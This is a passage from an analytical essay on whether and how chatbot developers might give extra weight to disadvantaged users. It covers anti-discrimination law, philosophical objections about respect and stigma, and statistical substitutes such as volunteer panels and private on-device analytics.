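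Some states used race itself to decide who got scarce COVID-19 treatments. In late 2021 New York told providers to count "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor when deciding which patients to treat first. Alito (2023), in *Roberts v. McDonald*, describes this as using race as a proxy for health risk. Minnesota and Utah gave patients points for race in their scoring systems, but dropped those points in January 2022 amid threats of legal action.

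Two New Yorkers sued, but the courts dismissed their case for lack of standing, which requires a claimant to have suffered, or be about to suffer, a real injury. The courts did not decide whether the policy was constitutional. The state's *Brief for Respondent* (Underwood, Murdukhayeva and Trento, 2023) argued that any harm depended on "a highly attenuated chain of events that may never occur", since the men would have had to catch COVID-19, seek treatment during a shortage, and lose out because of their race. In June 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Justice Alito agreed, since the shortage was long over, but wrote that there would be a very strong case for prompt review if any government adopted such a policy again.

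So neither policy led to a ruling that a developer could rely on. The area indices are the safer model, because they included measures of hardship and could work without classifying any individual by race. But California's officials spoke openly about racial equity, and under the Justice Department's 2025 guidance, an opponent could use such statements as evidence that the state chose its index as a proxy for race.

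### Extra weight for users who write in Somali

Suppose a developer gives a weight of 3 to people who write to its chatbot in Somali, because surveys in several countries show that they are poorer on average than other users.

In **evaluation**, everyone gets the same update whatever their language, so a claim of direct discrimination would be weak. An indirect claim is conceivable in Europe. If the chosen update improved answers in Somali but worsened those in Polish, Polish speakers could say that the developer's method put them at a disadvantage, and the developer would have to justify it. No court appears to have decided whether a formula for comparing two versions of a product counts as a practice that can discriminate. The developer can easily avoid the sensitive-data problem here by paying translators to write test questions in Somali instead of using customers' conversations.

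In **training**, the developer could give Somali conversations three times the influence of others. Anyone who writes in Somali would benefit, including a rich Somali speaker and a Swedish aid worker who has learned the language. The developer's legal position is strongest if the model starts out worse in Somali, as models often do in languages with little written material online, because the extra weight then brings Somali users' service up to the standard others already get. Once the answers are equally good, the developer needs another justification for continuing the extra weight, such as section 158 in Britain. If it trains on real conversations in Europe, it should also assume that a "writes in Somali" label may count as data about ethnic origin.

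In individual responses, answering in Somali when the user writes in Somali is good service. The legal risk comes when users compete for something. If the developer puts people who write in Somali first in the queue for a human adviser, others wait longer because they wrote in English.

European courts would first have to decide whether language is a proxy for ethnicity. In CHEZ, the CJEU listed language as one marker of an ethnic group, but in Jyske Finans it said that no single criterion is enough to establish ethnic origin. A British employment tribunal ruled in 1986 that English-only speakers and Welsh speakers in Wales are not separate ethnic groups. Even if a court treated weighting by language as neutral, the developer would still have to show that it needed such a crude measure of poverty.

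In the United States, four Supreme Court justices suggested in 1991 that in some communities a language might have to be treated as a surrogate for race, but the court has never adopted that rule. Section 1981 would apply only if a court accepted a similar view, or if the developer had chosen Somali to favor an ethnic group. California law is clearer because the Unruh Act lists primary language among its protected characteristics. A developer that moved users who write in Somali to the front of the queue there would be in much the same position as the car wash that offered discounts to women.

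The developer could avoid most of this by asking everyone who requests an adviser, in any language, whether they are struggling to pay for essentials. Some people would exaggerate, but the developer would be ranking users by hardship, which few discrimination laws treat as a protected characteristic. A poor user who writes in English would also no longer wait behind a financially comfortable one who writes in Somali.

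## Is it fair to treat users by an estimate of their disadvantage?

A proxy for disadvantage can be legal and still be unfair. Few laws protect people from being treated as poor, so a chatbot that guessed which users were poor and talked down to them might not break any law. Some of the most serious objections to weighting by estimated disadvantage come from philosophers who want to help the worse off.

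### The case for using an estimate

A developer still decides who benefits even if it ignores how well off its users are. For example, averaging over conversations gives more influence to heavy users, who are probably better off on the whole.

That argument supports counting every person once, which doesn't require estimating anyone's poverty. Giving the poor extra weight also requires the priority view. In *Private Discrimination* (2006), the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen adopts Richard Arneson's version, in which a gain has more moral value the larger it is, the worse the recipient's life can be expected to go without it, and the more the recipient deserves it. A developer has no good way to judge desert and can leave it out. The other two factors justify using even a rough estimate of users' disadvantage, provided that doing so shifts benefits towards worse-off people on average and does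 little harm in other ways.

Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination as treating people differently, to someone's relative disadvantage, because they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if membership in it matters in many areas of social life, which is true of groups based on sex or religion but not eye color. Giving extra weight to people who write in Somali probably fits this definition, even if it leaves nobody worse off than before. But he thinks discrimination is wrong only when some alternative would produce more moral value, so a classification that helps badly-off people enough is not wrong.

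On rival accounts, discrimination can wrong people without harming them, because it disrespects them or makes them social inferiors. According to *Wrongful Discrimination*, all these accounts have difficulty with discrimination by algorithms, and no single account is likely to explain every case. A developer therefore can't settle whether its weights are fair by showing that they do more good than harm.

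### Does an estimate fail to treat people as individuals?

A Pakistani engineer might complain that a system which gives her extra weight for living in Pakistan fails to treat her as an individual. The legal scholar Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), argues that statistical inference is not disrespectful in itself. On his account, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they shape their own lives through their choices, so treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of those choices. A bar association fails to do this if it rejects an applicant over an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has reformed.

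People mostly do not choose to be poor as a way of defining themselves, so a system can estimate a user's income from her postcode without ignoring anything about her character. The danger is that it will then infer from her poverty what she wants or can do. If a poor user asked a chatbot how to register a company and it replied with tips on cutting food bills, it would be ignoring her plans.

Lippert-Rasmussen adds that judging people one by one is not always fairer. A judge who estimates individual traits badly may come closer to giving people what they are due by going by group membership. A developer whose model guesses traits as unreliably as Llama 3.3 guessed women's gender might do better to use averages from a good survey, even though they seem less personal.

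### When does a classification demean people?

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, holds that a classification is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. This depends on what the act means in its social setting, so a classification can demean people even if the motive is kind. Simons (2020) describes her later proposal that the underlying value is a duty to treat people "as equals", and traces the phrase to Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin's example was a parent with two children, one of them dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine would give both children an equal chance but would not show them equal concern. Weighting people unequally can therefore be a way of treating them as equals.

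A formula that counts one person's gain three times as much as another's is still uncomfortable. Lippert-Rasmussen describes a kind of discrimination based on the view that some people's interests matter more, and his example is apartheid. Priority weights differ from this because they depend on a person's level of welfare. The same formula applies to everyone, so a comfortable user who loses her job and her home gets a higher weight. A fixed weight for a language is different, because a Somali speaker who becomes rich keeps it. A developer that uses such a proxy should revise it as the evidence changes, or it will have given a group a permanent status.

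Eidelson points out that some disrespect depends on convention, like that of a raised middle finger. A developer can avoid much of this disrespect by choosing its words well. For example, "hardship support" is a better name for a queue than "low-status users", even if both refer to the same people.

Lippert-Rasmussen treats stigma as a harm that, unlike most harms, spreads to strangers. If people see one member of a group as inferior, they are likely to think less of its other members too. Such harms also accumulate, so he assesses discriminatory acts together as well as individually. Hellman (2014), reviewing his book *Born Free and Equal?*, called his argument for a harm-based account provocative and his critique of its competitors insightful and fair. On both accounts, a chatbot that is slightly condescending to millions of poor people does something seriously wrong, even if each remark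 is trivial.

### Shame and pity

In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, Wolff (1998) considered a person who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for benefits, she must admit to herself that she lacks talent and then convince an official of it. Wolff called this a "shameful revelation". He concluded that fairness and respect can conflict even in an ideal egalitarian society, and that such a society would have a reason to pay benefits unconditionally.

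Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies that people feel shame only if they believe they lack a quality they need in order to have value. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society would not think that anyone's value depends on marketable talent, so they would not be ashamed to reveal that they had little. Firth offers this defense only for the ideal society, but a developer deals with users in existing societies, where many people are ashamed of being poor.

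The developer can do more by changing what it asks. A question about unpaid bills concerns a person's circumstances, not her talents, and if the developer accepts her answer without proof, she doesn't have to make a case against herself. The developer can also count shame as a harm, a response that Firth discusses and thinks concedes Wolff's point. Prioritarians would give this harm extra weight because the people who feel the shame are badly off.

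Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects to the reasons for helping as well as to the process. She criticizes luck egalitarianism, the view that justice compensates people for undeserved bad luck. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends a letter with each compensation check. The Board tells disabled people that their defects make their lives less worth living, and tells the untalented that it regrets how little they have to offer. A chatbot developer might similarly write: "Your life is going worse than other people's, so we have tripled the weight of your conversations." Anderson argues that keeping the reasons secret would not help, because a policy based on people's inferiority expresses pity whether or not they hear of it.

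Anderson's distinction between pity and compassion partly answers her objection. People feel pity when they see someone as worse off than themselves, whereas they feel compassion in response to suffering itself. Priority weights are closer to compassion because they depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms. But compassion ends when the suffering does, while a concave transform still favors a person with a welfare score of 81 over one with a score of 100. A developer that takes Anderson's point seriously could give extra weight only to people whose welfare falls below a threshold for real hardship.

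A system that weights users by disadvantage should also avoid asking who is to blame for it. Crisp (2003) discusses a case of Larry Temkin's in which John is much worse off than Judy, in one version through his own choice and in another through bad luck. Temkin thinks that a compassionate person would be concerned for John in both versions but less inclined to help him in the first. Anderson, by contrast, gives the example of the Red Cross, which helps all victims of a war, including the aggressors. A developer that reads only John's chats can seldom tell whether choice or bad luck caused his disadvantage, and a system that tried to find out would make the intrusive judgments that Anderson condemns.

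Anderson also wants remedies to match the injustice. If the model answers worse in Somali, Somali speakers can demand better answers as equals, without anyone having to call their lives inferior. But if the system already serves poor users as well as everyone else, the extra weight they get rests on their being badly off, and the developer has to defend it as compassion.

### The people the estimate gets wrong

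These arguments mostly assume that the developer knows who is badly off. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the proxy flags 120 of the 200 worse-off users and 120 of the others. If flagged users get a weight of 3 and everyone else gets a weight of 1, the weights add up to 1,480.

| User | Number | Share of total weight for each, without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off, flagged | 120 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
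| Worse off, missed | 80 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Better off, wrongly flagged | 120 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Better off, not flagged | 680 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Worse-off users as a group get 30% of the total weight instead of 20%. But each of the 80 whom the proxy missed has about a third less influence than she would under plain averaging. She can complain that a policy meant to help people like her has made her count for less, and that some of the weight she lost went to people who don't need it. The developer can answer that every rule makes mistakes and that plain averaging would do less for worse-off users overall. This answer is fair only if the developer has looked for a better proxy and gives her some way to correct the error.

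People whom the proxy wrongly flags have less to complain about, because their interests get more weight, but they can still object to the label. Anderson notes that most people who identify with the Deaf community do not regard deafness as a grievous defect. A Deaf user who learned that a developer had classed her as disadvantaged might reasonably be insulted, even if she benefited from it.

For a prioritarian, errors that follow group lines matter more over many decisions, because they tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. In a single decision they may matter no more than other errors, since a missed woman loses no more than an equally poor man who is missed. Suppose that five services each miss 40% of poor people. If their errors are unrelated, all five miss only about 1% of poor people, but if every service misses the same 40%, those people never get any extra weight. Different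 proxies are likely to fail together along lines of sex, language and ethnicity. A concave transform also counts repeated losses to one person as worse than the same losses spread over several equally poor people.

Eidelson argues that when bias distorts the evidence about some people, taking their race into account can be part of treating them as individuals. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its proxy misses most poor women could take sex into account to correct its estimates, where the law allows it.

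### Asking or inferring?

Asking users about their circumstances has two clear moral advantages over inferring them silently. It gives the developer better evidence, and it lets users know that their circumstances are being used, so they can object or correct a mistake. Silent inference spares people an awkward question, but a disadvantaged user whom the system overlooks has no way to find out.

Experience with public benefits suggests that some users won't answer questions about disadvantage. Many people who qualify for means-tested benefits never claim them. The reasons include shame, complicated forms and not knowing that the benefit exists, but it is hard to say how much each contributes. A developer can ask every user the same short question, so that the question itself singles nobody out, and let people skip it.

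People tell chatbots a great deal, although few of the messages that Zaman and Garimella studied concerned wealth or salary. The volunteers who donated their chat histories for the study are probably more open than most users. They also disclosed these things to get help with a task. Someone who mentions her debts while asking for a letter to her bank has not agreed to let the developer use them to rank her.

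Users' incentive to lie about hardship depends on what they gain from it. If claiming hardship moves a user up the queue for a human adviser, a false claim saves them an hour. A volunteer on a panel of several thousand testing two updates gains nothing by lying, and one false answer barely affects the result.

Even so, many users would have to lie before a question did worse than the proxy above. Suppose 90% of the 200 worse-off users say that they are struggling, and 180 of the 800 better-off users falsely say the same. Half of the yes answers would be true, just as half of the proxy's flags are correct, but the question would miss only 10% of the worse-off users instead of 40%. If shame kept half of the worse-off users from admitting that they were struggling, the question would miss more of them than the proxy does. Demanding proof would reduce lying but bring back the ordeal that Wolff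 described.

### What else could a company do with the score?

A disadvantage score is also an estimate of what someone can afford to pay. A company could use it to raise prices for better-off users, or to advertise expensive credit to people who are short of money. Anyone who stole the scores would have a list of people likely to fall for a fraudulent loan.

The harms of reusing the score fall on the people it was meant to help, so the developer has to set them against the benefits of the weights. A user whose score gets her a slightly better model but later exposes her to a ruinous loan is worse off overall. Lippert-Rasmussen's advice to judge sets of acts applies here, because the score makes later uses easier even if the first use is harmless.

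Legal limits on reuse and company promises help, but they may not last when managers change or the company is sold. Keeping no scores for individuals is safer. A developer can calculate a weight, use it and delete it, or measure hardship only in a volunteer panel whose records its sales staff never see.

### A weight used once in training a shared model

Suppose a developer surveys its users, finds that people who report hardship want more help with official letters and debts, and gives their feedback triple weight in one round of training. Everyone then uses the resulting model, which does not estimate any user's income.

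Eidelson's requirement is easy to meet, because the model answers each person's question without judging who she is. No one has to make a shameful revelation if the survey was voluntary. The developer may still act out of pity in Anderson's sense, since that depends on its reasons, but it has a good reply if it is responding to real hardship or repairing worse service. The risk that the survey answers will be reused ends if the developer deletes them after training.

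Users whom the estimate misjudges have a weaker complaint here. A poor user who skipped the survey still benefits from a model that is better at debt letters, because she gets the same model as everyone else. She loses out if her needs differ from those of the people who answered. If the survey mostly reached poor men, the model will improve at what poor men ask for, and poor women will have less influence on it than they would have had without the weights. The most serious objection to this use is therefore that the errors may disadvantage particular groups. Better-off users can also complain that the model improved less for them, although a prioritarian will think the gains to poorer users can justify this.

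### A chatbot that takes its user to be poor

Suppose a chatbot infers from a woman's spelling and neighborhood that she has little money. She asks which laptop to buy for a video editing course, and the chatbot recommends only the cheapest models, none of which can run the editing software.

The priority view doesn't justify this, because giving extra weight to the welfare of the only person affected rarely changes which answer is best. The chatbot's only justification is that poverty is evidence about what will help her, and that fails here because she has said what the laptop is for. The chatbot has let a guess about her income override her plan, which is the failure Eidelson describes.

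The other objections are also stronger than in the training case. If the chatbot also simplifies its language, it demeans the user. She has revealed nothing shameful, but she may work out how the system has classified her, and so may a relative who reads the conversation on a shared account. A poor student wrongly classified as well off would never hear about student discounts. Any score the chatbot stores for the next conversation could also be used for advertising.

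A chatbot can still use what people choose to tell it. If the woman says she is behind on her rent, suggesting a refurbished laptop that can run the software is ordinary good advice. If she says nothing about money, the chatbot can ask for her budget. It can also mention student discounts to everyone who asks about a laptop for a course, which takes better-off users a few seconds to read and doesn't require guessing anyone's income.

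## What can be weighted when people cannot be identified?

A developer that lacks links, standing or permission can still give extra weight by using a substitute for person-level weighting. The table compares five substitutes.

| Substitute | What the developer must know | What it restores of person-level weighting | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling per account | Which conversations belong to each account | Heavy users no longer count for more, and the transform can apply to each account's average | An account may not be one person, and the scores do not reveal overall standing |
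| Weights by the seriousness of the need | What each conversation is about | Some extra weight for people in trouble | Comfortable people have emergencies, and poor people ask ordinary questions |
| Weights for large groups, such as countries or languages | Each conversation's group, and how well off its members are | Priority between groups | Everyone in a group gets the same weight |
| A consenting panel with a questionnaire | The usage and circumstances of some volunteers | All of it, among the volunteers | Volunteers differ from other users |
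| Weights computed on the user's device or in a clean room | Only weighted totals | All of it, if the device or clean room holds the right facts | The developer cannot see errors in those facts |

### Equal sampling per account

The developer picks accounts at random with equal probability and draws a fixed number of conversations from each. It then applies the person-level formula, with accounts in place of people. OpenAI's sample of up to six messages per user shows that a large service can draw conversations this way.

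Sampling just one conversation per account removes the volume effect. The developer can delete the account codes as soon as it has drawn the sample, then take the square root of each score and average the results to estimate the halfway formula. Sampling a second conversation from each account helps to show where the square root should be applied. For example, under policy P, two users had scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9 between them. Two conversations from the same account will have the same score if one user got both 1s, and different scores if each user got a 1 and a 9.

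The correction can be large. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers. The mean was 162 conversations per volunteer and the median was 60, so the less active half supplied less than a fifth of all conversations.

Accounts with only a few conversations have unreliable averages, but dropping them would undo part of the correction by removing the light users whom equal sampling is supposed to count.

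### Weights by the seriousness of the need

The developer can weight each conversation by what is at stake, without knowing who is asking. A classifier grades the need shown in each conversation, for example 1 for a recipe, 2 for a tax form and 5 for an eviction notice. The developer multiplies each conversation's score by its grade and averages the results. This method requires no account codes and resembles the priority for urgent needs that Parfit mentioned.

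The grade mixes two reasons for giving weight, the size of the benefit and priority for people who are worse off. An answer that prevents an eviction does far more good than a decent recipe, whoever receives it, and adding up interaction scores would already reflect this if the scores measured benefits properly. The grade partly corrects for a rating scale on which a perfect recipe and a perfect legal letter both get five stars. It reflects priority only to the extent that people with serious needs are worse off. For example, it gives a rich lawyer with chest pain a 5 and a destitute man who wants a cheap recipe a 1.

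Developers also lack a tested measure of seriousness. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) covers a related subject, signs of trouble in about 84,000 conversations on finance and health from a paid panel of 2,626 people in the United States. The two signs were users repeating or rewording a request and users asking for clarification after a misunderstanding.

Wang and colleagues treat signals such as repeated requests as signs of difficulty, which is different from seriousness. Research and comparison tasks showed more of these signs than average, and simple lookups showed fewer. If a developer weighted users by repeated requests, someone comparing investment funds could count for more than someone who asks once, clearly, how long she has to appeal against losing her benefits.

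### Weights for large groups

The developer chooses groups that are large enough to measure well, such as countries, and uses household survey data on living standards to work out a weight for each group. It then averages the interaction scores within each group and combines the weighted averages. The developer only needs to know one thing about each user, which is the group they belong to.

When a group is unequal, its weight should be the average of the transform's slopes at its members' welfare levels, because the slope at the group's average welfare is too low. Suppose half the users in country A have a welfare of 1 and half have 7, while everyone in country B has 9. With the square root, the slopes for the two halves of A are 0.50 and 0.19, which average 0.34. The slope in B is 0.17, so users in A get about 2.1 times the weight of users in B. Using the slope at A's average welfare of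 4, which is 0.25, would give them only 1.5 times the weight. The developer can calculate the average slope without identifying anyone, because the calculation requires only the distribution of welfare within the country.

The better weight is still the same for both halves of A, although the worse-off half should count three times as much as users in B and the better-off half only slightly more. The developer will therefore value an update that helps only the better-off half as much as one that gives the same gain only to the worse-off half.

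The household surveys also describe whole populations, whereas chatbot users in a poor country may be mostly well-paid early adopters. Group weights therefore work best when welfare varies widely between groups but little within them, and when the users resemble the people surveyed. Even then, one could object that a fixed weight for a language or country gives a group a permanent status.

### Panels that combine usage with a questionnaire

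A volunteer panel gives the developer both of the things it usually lacks: linked conversations and each person's own account of their circumstances.

Anthropic has built most of what this requires. In April 2026 it launched its Economic Index Survey, which asked Claude users about AI and their work, and in June it reported the first results linking survey answers to usage. For each respondent, it randomly sampled up to 20 sessions between mid-May and early June from its chatbot, coding and office-work tools. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions to reduce sampling noise, which left about 9,700 people.

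Anthropic says the survey is not representative of the general population. It invited a random sample of users, but some people may have been more willing to answer than others, and the five-session rule excluded infrequent users. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of workers in the United States. Only 12% were women, but that is more than 1,100 people, enough to estimate women's results separately.

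The results Anthropic reports are about work, and the closest measure of hardship among them is probably job insecurity. One in ten respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year. To measure overall standing, a developer would also have to ask about money, health and family.

Outside researchers have built similar panels without a developer's help, by paying people to donate their chat histories:

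- *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) combined a survey of Character.AI users with chat logs from 237 of them, who could remove sensitive passages first.
- *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories and questionnaires from 300 people, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.
- Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked their 1,252 volunteers for age and gender. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used the same panel to study the safety of health conversations, so one round of recruitment can support several evaluations.
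- Zaman and Garimella also asked their group of 212 Indian donors about income, education, religion and caste.

The last group comes closest to what a developer would need to weight users by welfare, because it combines full histories with self-reported incomes. But it includes only 212 people, too few to draw many conclusions about the poorest among them.

A donated history also records only how past versions of the system served someone. To compare two updates, the developer can send the panel's old opening messages to both and score the answers. This works less well for later messages, which depend on the answers people just received.

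### Who joins a panel?

Each condition for joining a study excludes some people, and refusals and dropouts remove more. More than half of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers had fewer than 100 conversations, too few to qualify for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) began with 2,884 experienced survey-takers who used ChatGPT every week. Of these, 767 completed the first study and donated their histories, and 425 (about 15% of the original group) provided usable data for a follow-up.

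The people missing from a dataset are sometimes the better-off ones. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, participants with higher well-being were less likely to donate their chats, while single people and those who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to. The researchers corrected for this by estimating each participant's chance of donating and adjusting their results accordingly, which was possible because the people who refused to donate had still answered the survey. A developer that knows nothing about the people who ignored its invitation cannot make the same correction.

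Suppose worse-off people make up 20% of a developer's users but only 8% of a panel of 1,000. The developer can make the panel match its users by giving each of the 80 worse-off members a weight of 20/8, or 2.5, and each of the other 920 a weight of 80/92, or about 0.87. These weights correct for who joined the panel, and the developer would apply any priority weight in addition to them.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. If scores vary equally in both groups, it is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this panel it is 1,000²/(80 × 2.5² + 920 × 0.87²), or about 836.

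The small loss understates the problem, because everything the developer learns about worse-off users still comes from 80 people. If the developer also gives worse-off people a priority weight of 3, each one's combined weight rises to 7.5 and the effective sample falls to 377.

| Worse-off members in a panel of 1,000 | Effective size without priority | Effective size with a priority weight of 3 |
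|---|---|---|
| 80 | 836 | 377 |
| 200 (their share of users) | 1,000 | 754 |
| 500 | 735 | 980 |

A developer that intends to give worse-off people more weight should therefore recruit a panel in which their share is larger than their share of users. With a priority weight of 3, they carry 600 of every 1,400 units of weight, so they would ideally make up about 43% of the panel.

A developer that recruits more worse-off people still needs a separate estimate of their share of its users, for example from asking a random sample of all users one short question about hardship. If the true share is 30% rather than 20%, each of the 80 worse-off members should have a weight of 3.75 instead of 2.5. The correction also assumes that the worse-off people who joined are like those who did not. If nobody without home internet joins, the weights only make the members who have it count for more.

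### Feedback from known people

A panel can also supply feedback for training. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early example, a public collection of ratings called PRISM. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries answered a survey about their backgrounds and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A code links each rating to the participant's profile. The researchers asked each person for six conversations, so nobody could dominate the data by having many more conversations than others.

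PRISM therefore has the data needed to average by person, but little information on how well off each person is. Its survey covered employment and education, for example, but not income. The ratings run from 1 to 100, and Kirk and colleagues caution that such scores are hard to compare between people.

They also used PRISM to test how the choice of participants affects everyone else. They let randomly drawn groups pick their favorite model, then measured how highly other people rated it. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, models picked by groups of 100 white people did better for the population as a whole than models picked by representative groups of 100, but worse for non-white participants. A developer that checks its panel only against the overall average could miss this loss.

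*Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026) uses a concave function to decide whose feedback to collect. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, starts with a set of personas, each with a written profile, and many pairs of answers. An AI model predicts which answer in each pair each persona would prefer. The developer can replace only 20% of these predictions with true labels and must choose which ones.

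A persona's utility, U, is 1 minus the average squared error in the labels for that persona, and a true label has no error. The developer chooses the labels that maximize this sum:

Σ wᵢ · h(Uᵢ + ε), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ

Here wᵢ is a fixed weight for persona i and ε is a small constant. At ρ = 1, an equal improvement counts equally for everyone with the same fixed weight. As ρ falls, the function gives more weight to personas whose preferences the labels represent badly. (At ρ = 0 the function is the logarithm.) The procedure has four steps:

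1. Three other AI models estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be.
2. The developer calculates how much each true label would add to the sum.
3. It buys the label that would add the most and updates that persona's utility.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

In the main test, ρ was −5 and a randomly chosen 10% of personas had double weight. Models trained on the resulting mixture of true and predicted labels predicted preferences better, on average, than a model trained on predicted labels alone. The average improvement was 75–86% of what a full set of true labels would have produced, compared with 50–59% for the best rival method tested.

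The percentages overstate the differences. The new method beat the competing method by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of average utility. Changing the welfare settings had even less effect, since no measure for personas in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points across the four settings tested. Most of the benefit came from identifying which predictions were wrong, and little came from choosing whom to favor.

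The method's concave function depends on how accurately the training data represent someone's preferences, not on how well off that person is. It gives more weight to a millionaire whose unusual tastes the AI model predicts badly than to a destitute woman with predictable tastes. The personas' preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, and the researchers picked the favored 10% at random. A developer could replace wᵢ with priority weights, but would have to get them from a questionnaire or another source.

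### Weights computed out of the developer's sight

The last substitute keeps facts about each person from the developer. Suppose a user answers a question about hardship on her phone, which also stores the scores of her conversations. The phone calculates her average score and priority weight, multiplies them and uploads the encrypted product. The developer receives only the total over all users. OpenAI's clean room did something similar for job data, with an outside vendor in place of the phone.

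*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google already runs that could compute the totals. Each phone attaches a list of permitted programs to its encrypted upload. The programs run on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. A key service, which is also sealed, gives the decryption key only to programs on the list. A small language model can classify each upload, such as a transcript from Google's Recorder app, and the system releases only totals with noise added. Outsiders can check the published code, but the system does not yet prevent leaks through clues such as a program's timing or the length of an encrypted file.

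The privacy guarantee covers one upload, so each phone reporting data for welfare weights should send a single figure for the whole period. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group several uploads from one user. Someone with two phones would still count twice.

The system also limits how much any upload can add to a total. If the analyst does not set this limit, the system sets it near the 83rd percentile of all contributions. Suppose everyone gains equally from an update, but 5% of users have a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1. The automatic limit will probably be 1, which removes the extra weight. The developer should set the limit itself and accept the additional noise, which matters most in small groups.

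The list of permitted programs also limits how many times the system may use an upload. A developer that sees the result for the square root and then wants to try the logarithm may have to collect the data again. It can avoid this by requesting the table described earlier, which gives rounded average scores for each hardship answer.

None of this makes the facts on the phone more accurate. If the user skips the hardship question and the phone guesses her income from what she types, the guess will be as unreliable as one made on the developer's servers, and the developer will have no individual records to help it find the mistake. The developer could ask a small panel of users to share both their answers and their phones' guesses, then compare them to estimate the error rate.
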